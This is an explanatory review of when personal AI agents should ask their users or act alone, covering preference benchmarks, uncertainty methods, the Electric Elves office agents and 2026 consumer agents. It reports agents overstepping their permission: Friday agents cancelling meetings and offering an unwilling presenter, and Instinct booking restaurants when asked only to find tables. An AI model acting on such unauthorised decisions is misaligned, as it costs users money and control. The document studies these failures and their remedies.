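The agents could nearly always follow a rule once they had it, but they rarely got one. Even when the researchers told them they could ask, six of the eight models asked at most once in seven sessions. Ordering them to ask didn't help much, because only 4 to 10 per cent of the resulting questions matched a hidden rule.

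The low pass rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept a final task only if an agent without the rule usually failed it, so low scores were expected. Their scoring also counts a sensible question as a miss if it concerns something outside the user's list. A human assistant in the first month of a job would often miss too. None of this explains why most of the models hardly asked anything when invited to.

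A good time for an agent to ask about a preference is when the user makes a related request. For example, when the calendar assistant's user asks for the dial-in number of a client call, the assistant could ask whether they phone in to other meetings too. In ATRBench, 72 per cent of the rules had at least one earlier session involving the same kind of action, so the agents had many such opportunities to ask.

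### Preferences that no early question would find

Users can't always say in advance what they want. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel tasks with four kinds of preference. Some are firm, but the user doesn't mention them until asked. Others are flexible, but the user says so only when the agent has trouble meeting them. Some can't be met, for instance because a colour is out of stock, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. The last kind forms only when the user learns something new. For example, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes may want them once the agent mentions a pair that has them.

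The strongest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the following scores out of 100 on the tasks it completed.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 80 | 88 |
| Flexible | 93 | 93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable alternative | 82 | 61 |
| Formed on learning something new | 23 | 65 |

Flexible preferences look easiest partly because the agent gets some credit even when it doesn't meet them. New preferences were the hardest in shopping, where the user could react to the right feature only after the agent happened to mention it. No model satisfied all of a user's preferences in more than 29.1 per cent of tasks.

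A calendar user might form a preference of this last kind after learning that cancelling the series also gives up the meeting room for the rest of the year. If the assistant asks only "Should I cancel the series?", the user may say yes and regret it, so the assistant needs to describe the consequences as well as ask for a decision.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, study preferences that depend on present circumstances. They gave 56 invented users more than 2,000 preferences and scattered the evidence through past conversations and records of orders, searches and reviews. The agents then attempted a series of tasks for each user, such as ordering a delivery or booking travel, while some of the preferences changed. Even with the full history, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 50 per cent of the tasks on average, and it completed 34 per cent of them on all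 four attempts.

In some tasks, the right choice also depended on a fact missing from both the history and the request. In the calendar example, the user might prefer phone meetings when travelling, and the assistant would have to find out whether they are travelling this week. Claude models averaged 27.4 on these tasks and 46.0 on ordinary personalised ones. DeepSeek models scored 27.8 and 44.1.

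Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recognise what they don't know. That probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it, because these tasks also require the agent to find a conditional preference and apply it correctly. Even when the researchers gave the models each user's true preferences, Claude averaged only 51.2 on the benchmark. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help here either. Kimi-K2.6 completed 38 per cent of the tasks without it and 29 per cent with it.

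### Asking the user or checking the records

An assistant can look some things up instead of asking the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop and an airline. In 89.1 per cent of them, the missing information was about the world, such as the state of a booking or the company's rules, and in the other 10.9 per cent it was something only the user could know. Customer service depends heavily on company databases, so the split is probably different for a personal assistant.

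Their method, PROUR, decides where to look by having a language model propose $K$ interpretations of what the user wants. For each interpretation $k$, it estimates a probability $p_k$ for every possible next action, and $\bar p$ is the average of these estimates. *Entropy*, written $H$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when one action is certain. PROUR calculates

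$$A = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

The agent asks the user when $A$ is large, meaning that different interpretations call for different actions. It checks the records when $B$ is large, meaning that the right action is unclear even under a fixed interpretation. If both are small, it acts.

Suppose the calendar assistant has two interpretations. If the user has no use for the meeting, it should cancel the series, and if they phone in, it should leave the series alone. The right action is certain under each interpretation, so $B$ is 0 and $A$ is about 0.69, well above PROUR's threshold of 0.25 for asking. Now suppose the user clearly wants to leave the meeting, but it is unclear whether they organise it. An organiser would have to cancel the series, while a guest would only have to decline it. This doubt is the same under both interpretations,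 so $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 0.69. The assistant can resolve it by reading the invitation.

The researchers also trained a small model to write useful questions and database queries. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average number of steps.

| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Asking the user only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
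| Checking records only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 21.3 |

Combining the two sources gave the highest average success rate with the fewest steps. Checking alone did slightly better on the airline tasks, but there were only 50 of them, so that lead means little. The success rates are low because the main agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B. With a stronger main agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the average from 37 to 48 per cent.

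Checking can fail when the records are wrong, as the attendance reports were. The calendar assistant would have needed some sign that the reports might be wrong before it checked other sources.

### Guarantees from past cases

REVOIR and PROUR both rely on a language model's estimates of its own uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* is an older statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known error rate. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied it to robots and called the result KnowNo.

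Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists several possible actions and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The robot needs a cutoff score below which it rules an action out.

KnowNo sets this cutoff with a *calibration set*, a collection of earlier situations for which people have marked the right option. For each of the $n$ situations, it subtracts the right option's score from 1, which gives a large number when the model did badly. It then sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

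$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the designer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this number $\hat q$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, $k$ is 90. If the ninetieth number is 0.8, the robot keeps options that score at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

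The method guarantees that the right option will be among those the robot keeps in at least $1-\varepsilon$ of new cases. This holds even if the language model's scores are poor, but poor scores leave more options open and so lead to more questions. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, or more exactly that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of old and new cases would have been equally likely.

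A robot that errs in 10 per cent of all cases can err much more often in the cases where it acts without asking. Suppose it asks in 80 per cent of cases, always with the right option on its list, and acts without asking in the other 20 per cent. Half of the actions it takes without asking could be wrong, and its overall error rate would still be within the guaranteed 10 per cent.

One user's history is often too short for the method. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the sorted list has no such position, and the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99. Four Mondays could support a guarantee of 80 per cent at most, and only if the assistant knew the right decision for each one, which blank attendance reports don't show. A user's habits also change, so last year's cases are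 a poor match for this year's.

Developers could calibrate on data from many users instead, but the guarantee would hold only on average across users. If one user in twenty joins meetings by phone, an assistant could be wrong about all of those users and still meet a 95 per cent target.

A later method, introspective planning (2024), tries to reduce unnecessary questions. The language model uses stored examples of how to reason about ambiguous instructions before it scores the options. This produced smaller sets of options, so the robot asked less often. Other researchers adapted conformal prediction to open-ended text, which has no fixed list of options.

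In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that accurate confidence at each step of a long task doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time at each of ten steps completes about 60 per cent of tasks without an error if its mistakes are independent, but 95 per cent if they always occur together. KnowNo deals with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, which requires examples of complete tasks. In experiments with four models, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

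### The burden of questions

An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure can be as tiresome as one that never asks. Many of the agents' questions in *iPrefBench* were unnecessary. If the calendar assistant asked every Monday whether its user would be phoning in, the user would lose about 50 units a year, half as much as from the wrong cancellation. Storing the first answer would reduce that loss to 1 unit.

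Asking too many questions can also stop an agent from finishing its task. *ACCORD* told agents to decide before every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. Claude and the GPT models changed little. Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it ran out of turns, and its completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 95.7 to 22.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 100 to 57 per cent. A simulated user replies straight away, but the Electric Elves office agents had to decide what to do when nobody answered in time.

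In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study whether agents remember how a user wants to be helped. Their benchmark, MemPABench, which appeared in October 2026, covers 14 of these preferences, including how much the agent may do on its own, whether it should contact the user unprompted, and how it should ask for missing information. A user's preferences may differ between work and home. For instance, a user may let the agent act freely on office tasks but insist on approving any message to their family.

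Each agent worked with four simulated users, disguised versions of characters from television comedies, for 99 sessions spread over four fictional months. The users never stated their preferences but reacted when the agent violated one. Each user changed five preferences after a bad experience. At the end, the agent had to choose the right way to help in new situations.

Agents without memory chose correctly 49.6 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 45.2 per cent expected from random choice. Three systems that search stored conversations or notes for relevant passages also scored about 50 per cent. Agents that kept one running file of notes and read all of it every time reached 59.2 per cent. These scores measure how often agents picked the user's preferred way of working, not how many questions they repeated.

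The search-based systems had trouble retrieving relevant preferences. In one case, all three had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder. When the agent later considered sending another, they retrieved notes about earlier events instead, and the agent sent it. Across a sample of 334 decisions, these systems supplied a relevant preference only 7 times, while the file of notes supplied one in 60 of 111 decisions.

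Reading the whole file also had a drawback, because agents applied work preferences to private life and vice versa. When a user wanted different things in the two settings, agents with the file got both right in 14.4 per cent of cases, compared with 21.8 per cent for agents with no memory. A calendar assistant that learned to stop asking about team meetings might also stop asking about a family dinner.

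When the researchers told the agents exactly which preference applied, the agents picked it almost every time but didn't always act on it. Some users wanted the agent to collect missing details through a series of questions or a structured list. Agents that had correctly chosen one of these styles often still asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

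## Electric Elves: office agents that cancelled meetings by mistake

Unlike the simulated users in these tests, real users may be driving, teaching or asleep when an agent needs a decision, and other people may be waiting for the answer. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members personal agents that had to deal with both problems, in a project called Electric Elves. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes the project's purpose as taking over some of the dozens of everyday tasks that keep an organisation running, such as passing on information and keeping track of activities. In an earlier paper with the same title, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (2000) imagined organisations, including military ones, in which every member had an agent.

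Each agent was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, and acted for one person. It could reschedule meetings when its user was late, offer its user as a presenter, order lunch, and post its user's whereabouts on a web page. It asked questions on the user's workstation, a handheld computer or an early internet phone, and it could track some users by GPS. Scerri and colleagues, who built the agents' decision-making, report that ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Five to ten Fridays usually ran around the clock, along with two agents that helped match people to tasks.

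Friday's hardest and most frequent task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. It could tell the other attendees that the user was or wasn't coming, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or ask the user. It often couldn't determine where the user was or what they intended, but asking constantly would have made it useless.

### Two decision trees and a time limit

The first Fridays learned much as Calendar Apprentice, the scheduling program from Carnegie Mellon, did. They used C4.5, a program that builds *decision trees*. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a recommendation. A tree for meetings might first ask whether the user is in the building and then how many people are coming.

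Whenever Friday had to make a decision, it recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user what to do. From these records it learned a decision tree that recommended actions. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and it learned a second tree from the answers. If the second tree recommended acting alone, Friday did whatever the first tree recommended. Otherwise it left the decision to the user.

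The second tree was an attempt to learn when Friday had a user's permission to act. Unlike the user in the calendar example, these users had at least been asked for their consent. But they consented to "such decisions", and the tree determined which later decisions counted. Someone who let Friday postpone a chat with a student might not have known that the tree would extend this permission to a meeting with a visitor.

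Early tests were promising, but the researchers soon found that when Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it would wait indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room without hearing anything. The researchers therefore had Friday act on its own if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

The time limit affected only the decisions that Friday had learned to leave to its user. When the limit ran out, Friday made those decisions itself. Five minutes was also too short for many questions. Scerri and colleagues estimated that replies took five minutes on average at a workstation, an hour on a handheld, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. They assumed that a user who hadn't yet replied was equally likely to reply in the next minute, however long Friday had already waited. On these figures, five minutes would pass without a reply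 in 37 per cent of cases at a workstation, 92 per cent on a handheld, and 99.8 per cent for presentations.

### Four failures

When the group ran this version around the clock, the agent belonging to Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director. It had generalised too broadly from its training examples. Scerri and colleagues don't describe those examples, but an invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose Tambe was travelling during four meetings with students and told Friday to cancel each one. Whether he was travelling is enough to separate these four from the meetings that went ahead, so the decision tree doesn't need a test for who else is attending. If a meeting with the director then falls during another trip, the agent cancels that too.

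A decision tree of this kind also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. It learns which action the user chose, but not that cancelling on a director does more harm than cancelling on a student.

David Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when a time limit forced it to act before he replied. A short postponement would have given him more time to reply and done much less damage.

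In another failure, Tambe's Friday offered him as a presenter although he was unwilling. It had learned too broad a rule from a few examples, and it acted on that rule when it got no reply within the time limit.

Another Friday agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total delay of about four hours. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule considered each postponement separately and ignored the nuisance of a long series of them. Neither overgeneralisation nor the time limit caused this failure. A single longer delay would have been far less annoying.

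Scerri and colleagues report no case of an agent concluding from a few absences that its user never attends a recurring meeting. The outcome most similar to the calendar example was the cancelled research meeting, but Friday cancelled it because a time limit had run out.

In theory, the trees would have learned to handle such cases from more examples, but Scerri and colleagues think this would have required a very large number.

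### Handing over a decision and taking it back

The researchers then replaced the single choice between acting and asking with a planned sequence of steps, called a *transfer-of-control strategy*. Friday could hand a decision to the user for a limited time and take it back if no reply came. It could also change its arrangements with other people to gain time, usually by postponing the meeting. The old five-minute rule was one such strategy, but it had been a mistake to use it for every decision.

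To compare sequences, Friday needs to know how good the user's decision and its own would be on average, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much harm the wait does, and how much harm a postponement does. If it asks the user and takes the decision back at time $T$, the sequence is worth

$$\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_u(t)-W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_f(T)-W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt.$$

$P(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, and $W(t)$ is the harm from waiting until then. $Q_u$ and $Q_f$ are the average values of a decision by the user and by Friday, including the harm from mistakes. The first integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the rest covers cases where Friday has to decide.

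In an example with invented numbers, a meeting is due to start and the user isn't there. The user's decision would be worth 10 units. Friday's guess would also be worth 10 units if right, which it would be nine times in ten, but a wrong guess would lose 70, so guessing is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 70 = 2$ units on average. The user has a 50 per cent chance of replying in any five minutes, and for simplicity any reply comes at the end of the five minutes. Keeping colleagues waiting loses 1 unit in the first five minutes, 2 in the next five, then 4, and so on. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 2 units but lets everyone go back to work in the meantime.

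| Sequence | Average value |
|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 2.0 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 5.0 |
| Ask, then decide after 10 minutes | 6.0 |
| Ask, then decide after an hour | −2.0 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, decide at the new starting time | 7.5 |

In the last sequence, the user replies within the first five minutes half the time, and that outcome is worth 9 units after subtracting 1 for the wait. If no reply comes, Friday postpones the meeting, and the user then has a seven in eight chance of replying before the new starting time. This outcome is worth 9 units on average, minus 1 for the earlier wait and 2 for the postponement, which leaves 6. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the sequence is worth 7.5 units on average.

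If the user had only a handheld, the chance of a reply in any five minutes would be about 8 per cent. The last sequence would then be worth 1.4 units and asking for five minutes would be worth 1.6, while deciding at once would still be worth 2. A postponement helps most when a reply is neither nearly certain nor very unlikely. Scerri and colleagues prove that no single sequence is best in every situation, and that any given number of postponements is best in some situation.

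They also work out that an agent should take a decision back from the user once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

That result is a reason not to limit how long the assistant waits for permission to cancel the Monday series. Nobody is standing in a meeting room in the meantime, so it could leave the question open for months.

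### Planning with states and costs

Friday also had to adapt to changes, such as the user leaving their desk, so the researchers used a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for planning under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or loss at each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state has to include any relevant history, such as how often Friday has already postponed the meeting.

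In the model for meetings, each state included who had control of the decision, whether they had replied, the original and current meeting times, and the user's location. Because the model divided time finely, each meeting had about 2,800 states. The model penalized keeping colleagues waiting, postponing the meeting, and interrupting the user, and it penalized a phone message more than a window on the screen. It rewarded getting a reply from the user, holding the meeting, and having the user there.

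To find the best action in every state, a planner calculates each state's value $V$, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The value of state $s$ depends on the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}M^a_{ss'}\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, with losses counted as negative, and $M^a_{ss'}$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The planner starts with rough values and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. The value of asking now therefore accounts for what Friday will do later if no reply comes. The resulting policy gives the best action for every state.

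In one of these policies, Friday first asks the user. If the user doesn't answer, Friday waits, then postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. If the user walks into the meeting room in the meantime, the state changes and so does the recommended action.

The planner discouraged each of the earlier failures. It counted wrongly cancelling a meeting as a large loss, so Friday asked the user before cancelling. It scored one long postponement higher than many short ones, and it ruled out a fourth postponement. When Friday's own judgement was poor, it could postpone the meeting to give the user more time instead of guessing.

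Friday's designers specified these losses themselves rather than having Friday learn them from its users. They also built in their own estimates of how people behave. Their knowledge made up for the scarce data, but it could also be wrong. For example, Friday assumed that a user who was away from the department shortly before a meeting would probably be late or absent. That was sensible in an office where people met in person, but it would lead an agent to misjudge a user who phones in from home.

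Scerri and colleagues tested how sensitive the policies were to the numbers they had chosen. As they increased the harm assigned to a postponement, the policy had Friday ask the user in more states at first, and then in fewer. When a postponement did little harm, Friday could risk a mistake without asking, and when it did great harm, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't postpone.

The number of questions followed the same curve when the researchers increased the harm from keeping colleagues waiting. At the upper end, Friday acted alone even though its judgement was poor, because a slow reply would have done too much harm. It also asked less as the user's expected reply time grew, and eventually not at all. A user who is hard to reach would therefore get the most independent agent. This follows from the losses in the model, but many users would probably prefer the opposite for serious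 decisions.

Small changes to the numbers usually had little effect on the policy near the values the researchers had chosen. At other values, small changes sometimes altered the policy drastically, especially changes to how much a meeting was worth without the user. The same numbers might therefore not suit another office.

### Seven months in the office

The Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings between June and December 2000. Some users had fewer than 20 of these meetings and others had more than 250. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own, and people made the rest. Most of these data probably come from the redesigned agents, since several people began using Friday daily only after the planner had replaced the decision trees.

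The agents also ran seven auctions to find a presenter for the group's research meetings. Each user's agent, called Friday, reported whether the user was able and willing to present. An agent picked the winner on its own in five auctions, and the team leader picked it in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

Scerri and colleagues compared the planner's decisions about meetings with the calculated values of a few simple sequences. Those values depend on the researchers' own estimates of reply times and losses.

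| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, decide |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
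| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. The first version's policy of asking and then waiting indefinitely had a value of −277 at best, and was vastly worse for large meetings.

In four of the six situations, the planner began with two postponements, which the simple calculation didn't predict. Apart from these, it always chose the sequence with the highest value, or one that tied for it. In the table, postponing after asking makes little difference at best. Most of the gain over deciding at once comes from asking first and taking back control of the decision later.

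The auctions were so similar that the researchers could replace the planner with three lines of code that always followed the same sequence. On the records of three past auctions, this code stopped accepting bids within a few hours of when the planner had.

Scerri and colleagues report that the redesigned agents never repeated the four failures or made any other catastrophic mistake. The agents still made small errors, typically handing a decision to the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent few emails about delayed meetings because the agents announced the delays, and people used the web page to find one another instead of walking around the building.

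Users also felt they had less privacy because their location was shown on a web page, and the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch raised security concerns. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. When people change their habits to suit the agent, its records no longer show what they would have done without it. An agent that learned from such records might wrongly infer that its user liked to be early.

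The evidence is stronger than a simulation's in one respect, because the meetings were real and mistakes wasted people's time. Nobody designed the 50 postponements as a test case, and they would have been hard to predict. But the main article's three authors were all users themselves, and they judged which mistakes counted as catastrophic. They understood the agents far better than ordinary office workers would, and they had good reason to put up with problems.

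The researchers also had no comparison group. When they replaced the decision trees, they changed the planning method, the use of explicit losses and the way Friday handled silence, among other things, so we can't tell how much each change helped. A simple rule never to cancel a meeting without an answer might have prevented two of the four failures, and perhaps they could have made the other changes later.

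The 700 meetings also cannot rule out rare disasters. If the redesigned agents had made no serious mistakes in any of them, and the meetings were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on such mistakes at about 0.43 per cent of meetings. At that rate, the busiest users could still have expected about one serious mistake in seven months. For all these reasons, and because one case is enough to show that a failure can happen, the four failures are more informative than the clean record that followed.

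### Rules that the planner may not break

Users who wanted to overrule Friday's planning knew things about themselves that the designers didn't, such as that they would always answer a question when they were at their desk. Hardly anyone could express this knowledge as rewards and probabilities, and Friday might have needed a great many interactions to learn it.

In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) therefore let users set *safety constraints*, which forbid or require certain behaviour whatever the agent has learned or calculated. They were responding to Weld and Etzioni (1994), who had asked in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* how an agent could recognise and avoid harmful actions, and what it should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm.

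The table lists the four types of constraint. Electric Elves users set rules like the first two examples, and the last two are invented.

| Type | What the policy must guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent never reaches this state | The meeting is at noon, when the user has lunch |
| Forbidden action | The agent never takes this action in this state | Doing anything except asking while the user is in the office at the time of the meeting |
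| Required state | The agent eventually reaches this state | Colleagues know whether the user is coming |
| Required action | The agent eventually reaches this state and takes this action there | Asking the user on the morning of the meeting |

"Never" means with probability 0, and "eventually" means with probability 1. Users entered their rules by filling in a form with features such as the time, their location and the action.

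To enforce the rules, the planner replaces the single value of each state with three:

$$V(s)=\langle F, N, U\rangle.$$

$F$ shows whether the agent might break a prohibition from this state on, $N$ lists the requirements it is certain to meet, and $U$ is the expected reward as before. When the planner compares two actions, it first rejects one that might break a prohibition if the other can't. If they are equal in that respect, it prefers the one that meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. It considers the expected reward only if the actions are still equal, so a higher reward can't make up for a broken rule.

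A prohibition on one state also rules out any earlier state that leads unavoidably to it. Suppose a meeting is at 11.30 and the user has forbidden meetings at noon. Friday may not postpone the meeting by 30 minutes. It may postpone it to 11.45, unless the user's other rules would then leave postponing it again to noon as the only option. In that case, the 11.45 state is also forbidden, and so is the first postponement. The planner treats a requirement as met if the current state or action meets it, or if every possible next state is certain to lead to its being met.

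Scerri and colleagues prove that the method works for prohibitions by sorting states according to the fewest steps in which the agent could break one. If that number is zero, the planner marks the state at once. It then marks states that are one step away, because a marked state can follow them, then states two steps away, and so on. It never marks a state from which the agent can never break a prohibition. An agent that follows the policy therefore has some chance of breaking a prohibition if it starts from a marked state, and none if it starts from an unmarked one.

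They only outline the similar proof for requirements. There is also an exception when an agent could loop for a while before meeting a requirement. The method then counts the requirement as unmet, even if the agent would eventually meet it with probability 1.

Constraints can conflict. One rule might require Friday to ask the user at 2 pm, and another might forbid any interruption between 2 and 3. The prohibition then takes priority, though designers can reverse this order. The agent can detect the conflict from the calculated values and warn the user.

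The rules also made planning faster, because they left fewer possibilities to consider. The researchers combined all the users' rules into a set of ten and applied them to a model with 2,760 states. The rules eliminated 1,180 states, reduced the average number of permitted actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5, and cut planning time by 28 per cent. For a larger model with 4,400 states, they cut it by 53 per cent. No individual user was able or willing to provide ten rules, and even all ten left most decisions to the planner. Scerri and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the rules prevented.

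A rule against cancelling anything without a reply would give the calendar assistant the hard limit on permission that Tang and colleagues recommend. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the planner's model, because the planner traces a prohibition back only through transitions that its model gives a nonzero probability. Users also have to write their rules in terms of things the agent can observe. "Never cancel a meeting that I want to keep" would be useless, because the agent would apply it using the same mistaken belief that caused the trouble.

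A strict rule can also bring back the problem that led to the time limit. If a user allows Friday only to ask and then doesn't answer, colleagues will again be waiting in the meeting room. A narrower rule that forbids only cancelling would still let Friday postpone the meeting or tell the others to start.

Users can also write rules only about dangers they have thought of. In the later paper *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that knows some side-effects of its actions are safe but is unsure about others. If it can't do its job with only the side-effects it knows are safe, it asks the user as few questions as possible about the others until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one. The user doesn't have to list every danger in advance, but the agent still has to recognise that an action has a side-effect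 worth asking about.

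## Personal agents in public use and what their users want

The ten users of the Electric Elves agents belonged to the research group that built them. In 2026, agents with much broader powers reached the public. Meta released Muse in early September, and OpenAI released a line of agents called dots on 29 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate by the market researcher Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. Few of these users know how their agent reaches its decisions, so it matters a great deal what the agent may do without asking them first.

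### What the agents remember and when they ask

Muse runs on a computer in the cloud and connects to the apps its user chooses, such as email and a calendar. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the user has mentioned only once. For instance, it can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. One mention of a nut allergy is enough to act on, but one remark such as "I can't face the Monday meeting" is not, because it may describe a single bad morning.

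According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the agent shows the user exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval before it does something like sending an email. Purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, users can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. They can also let it read their email but not send any. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* adds that Muse does some "low-risk" tasks without approval. Meta's examples of actions that need approval don't include cancelling a series of meetings, so whether Muse would ask first may depend on the user's settings.

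Dots also learn from their users' feedback and from connected apps. When a dot has no task, it looks through those apps for something useful to do. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes OpenAI as saying the tools for this background research are read-only, so the dot can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the user's computer. For other work, dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

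OpenAI gives the example of a dot that noticed a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. From the records alone, the dot could hardly have told whether the tester had forgotten the invoice or decided to waive the fee. The tester's approval confirmed that the fee had not been waived and gave the dot permission to send the invoice.

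Google's Personal Intelligence has used calendars since July 2026. According to *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026), it can add events and consider the user's schedule when answering. An event added by mistake is usually easier to undo than one cancelled by mistake.

These agents can learn only from the data they can access. Jesse Levey, who runs a health company near San Francisco, tried to have Muse manage his three children's activities, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Katherine Bindley, also published in Mint. He gave up because the information was scattered across text messages, WhatsApp groups, email and perhaps 65 apps, including one for the ski team. An agent connected only to his calendar would have treated many busy afternoons as free.

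### Instructions instead of guesses

Users can write rules for an assistant so that it doesn't have to infer them. In spring 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a calendar feature for Copilot, its workplace assistant, and began giving early users access. The user selects "Allow Actions" and then writes standing instructions in ordinary language, such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free". Copilot can accept or decline invitations, follow meetings (a response for people who can't attend but want to stay informed), and remove cancelled meetings. It accounts for the user's working hours and acts only on that user's calendar.

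Such an instruction both states a preference and gives permission. Four blank attendance reports would not affect Copilot's decision, because the user's absences don't create a rule. The listed actions also don't include cancelling a meeting that the user organises. If Copilot wrongly declined an invitation, it would still be a nuisance, but the meeting would go ahead for everyone else.

Written instructions can rely on incomplete information or conflict with each other. "If my calendar is free" works only if the calendar shows everything the user has to do. If a user takes a child to school at half past eight and never enters it, Copilot will accept their manager's nine o'clock meeting across town. The same user might also have written "Keep Friday afternoons clear" before the manager proposed a meeting on a Friday at three. The Electric Elves planner gave prohibitions priority in such conflicts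 and could warn the user, but Microsoft didn't explain in its announcement what Copilot does.

Instructions also go out of date, and users have to come up with them. No user of Electric Elves was willing to supply even ten rules. Written instructions therefore suit decisions that come up often and are easy to describe. An assistant could help with the rest by proposing a rule when it detects a pattern: "You've declined the last six invitations for Friday afternoon. Should I decline them from now on?" The user could then correct the wording before the rule took effect, as long as the assistant did not treat silence as approval.

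### The errors of 2026

People who used these agents in 2026 reported various errors, most of which did not come from a wrong belief about the user's habits or wishes.

Two restaurant bookings come closest to showing an agent acting on a wrong model of its user. In one, Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, used an agent from a startup called Instinct, which she could message from her phone. While she was travelling in New York, it told her it had gone ahead and booked a dinner. Mint reports that she had other plans that evening and that the agent had information about them. She had to tell it to cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant did. It isn't clear how the agent used that information, but it acted as if she was free and wanted the table. It already had the information it needed, so more data about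 her would not have helped.

Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, relays a similar case from Forbes. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked one, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. The agent may have been right that he wanted to eat out, but it misjudged what he was asking for, because a request to find a table doesn't include permission to reserve it.

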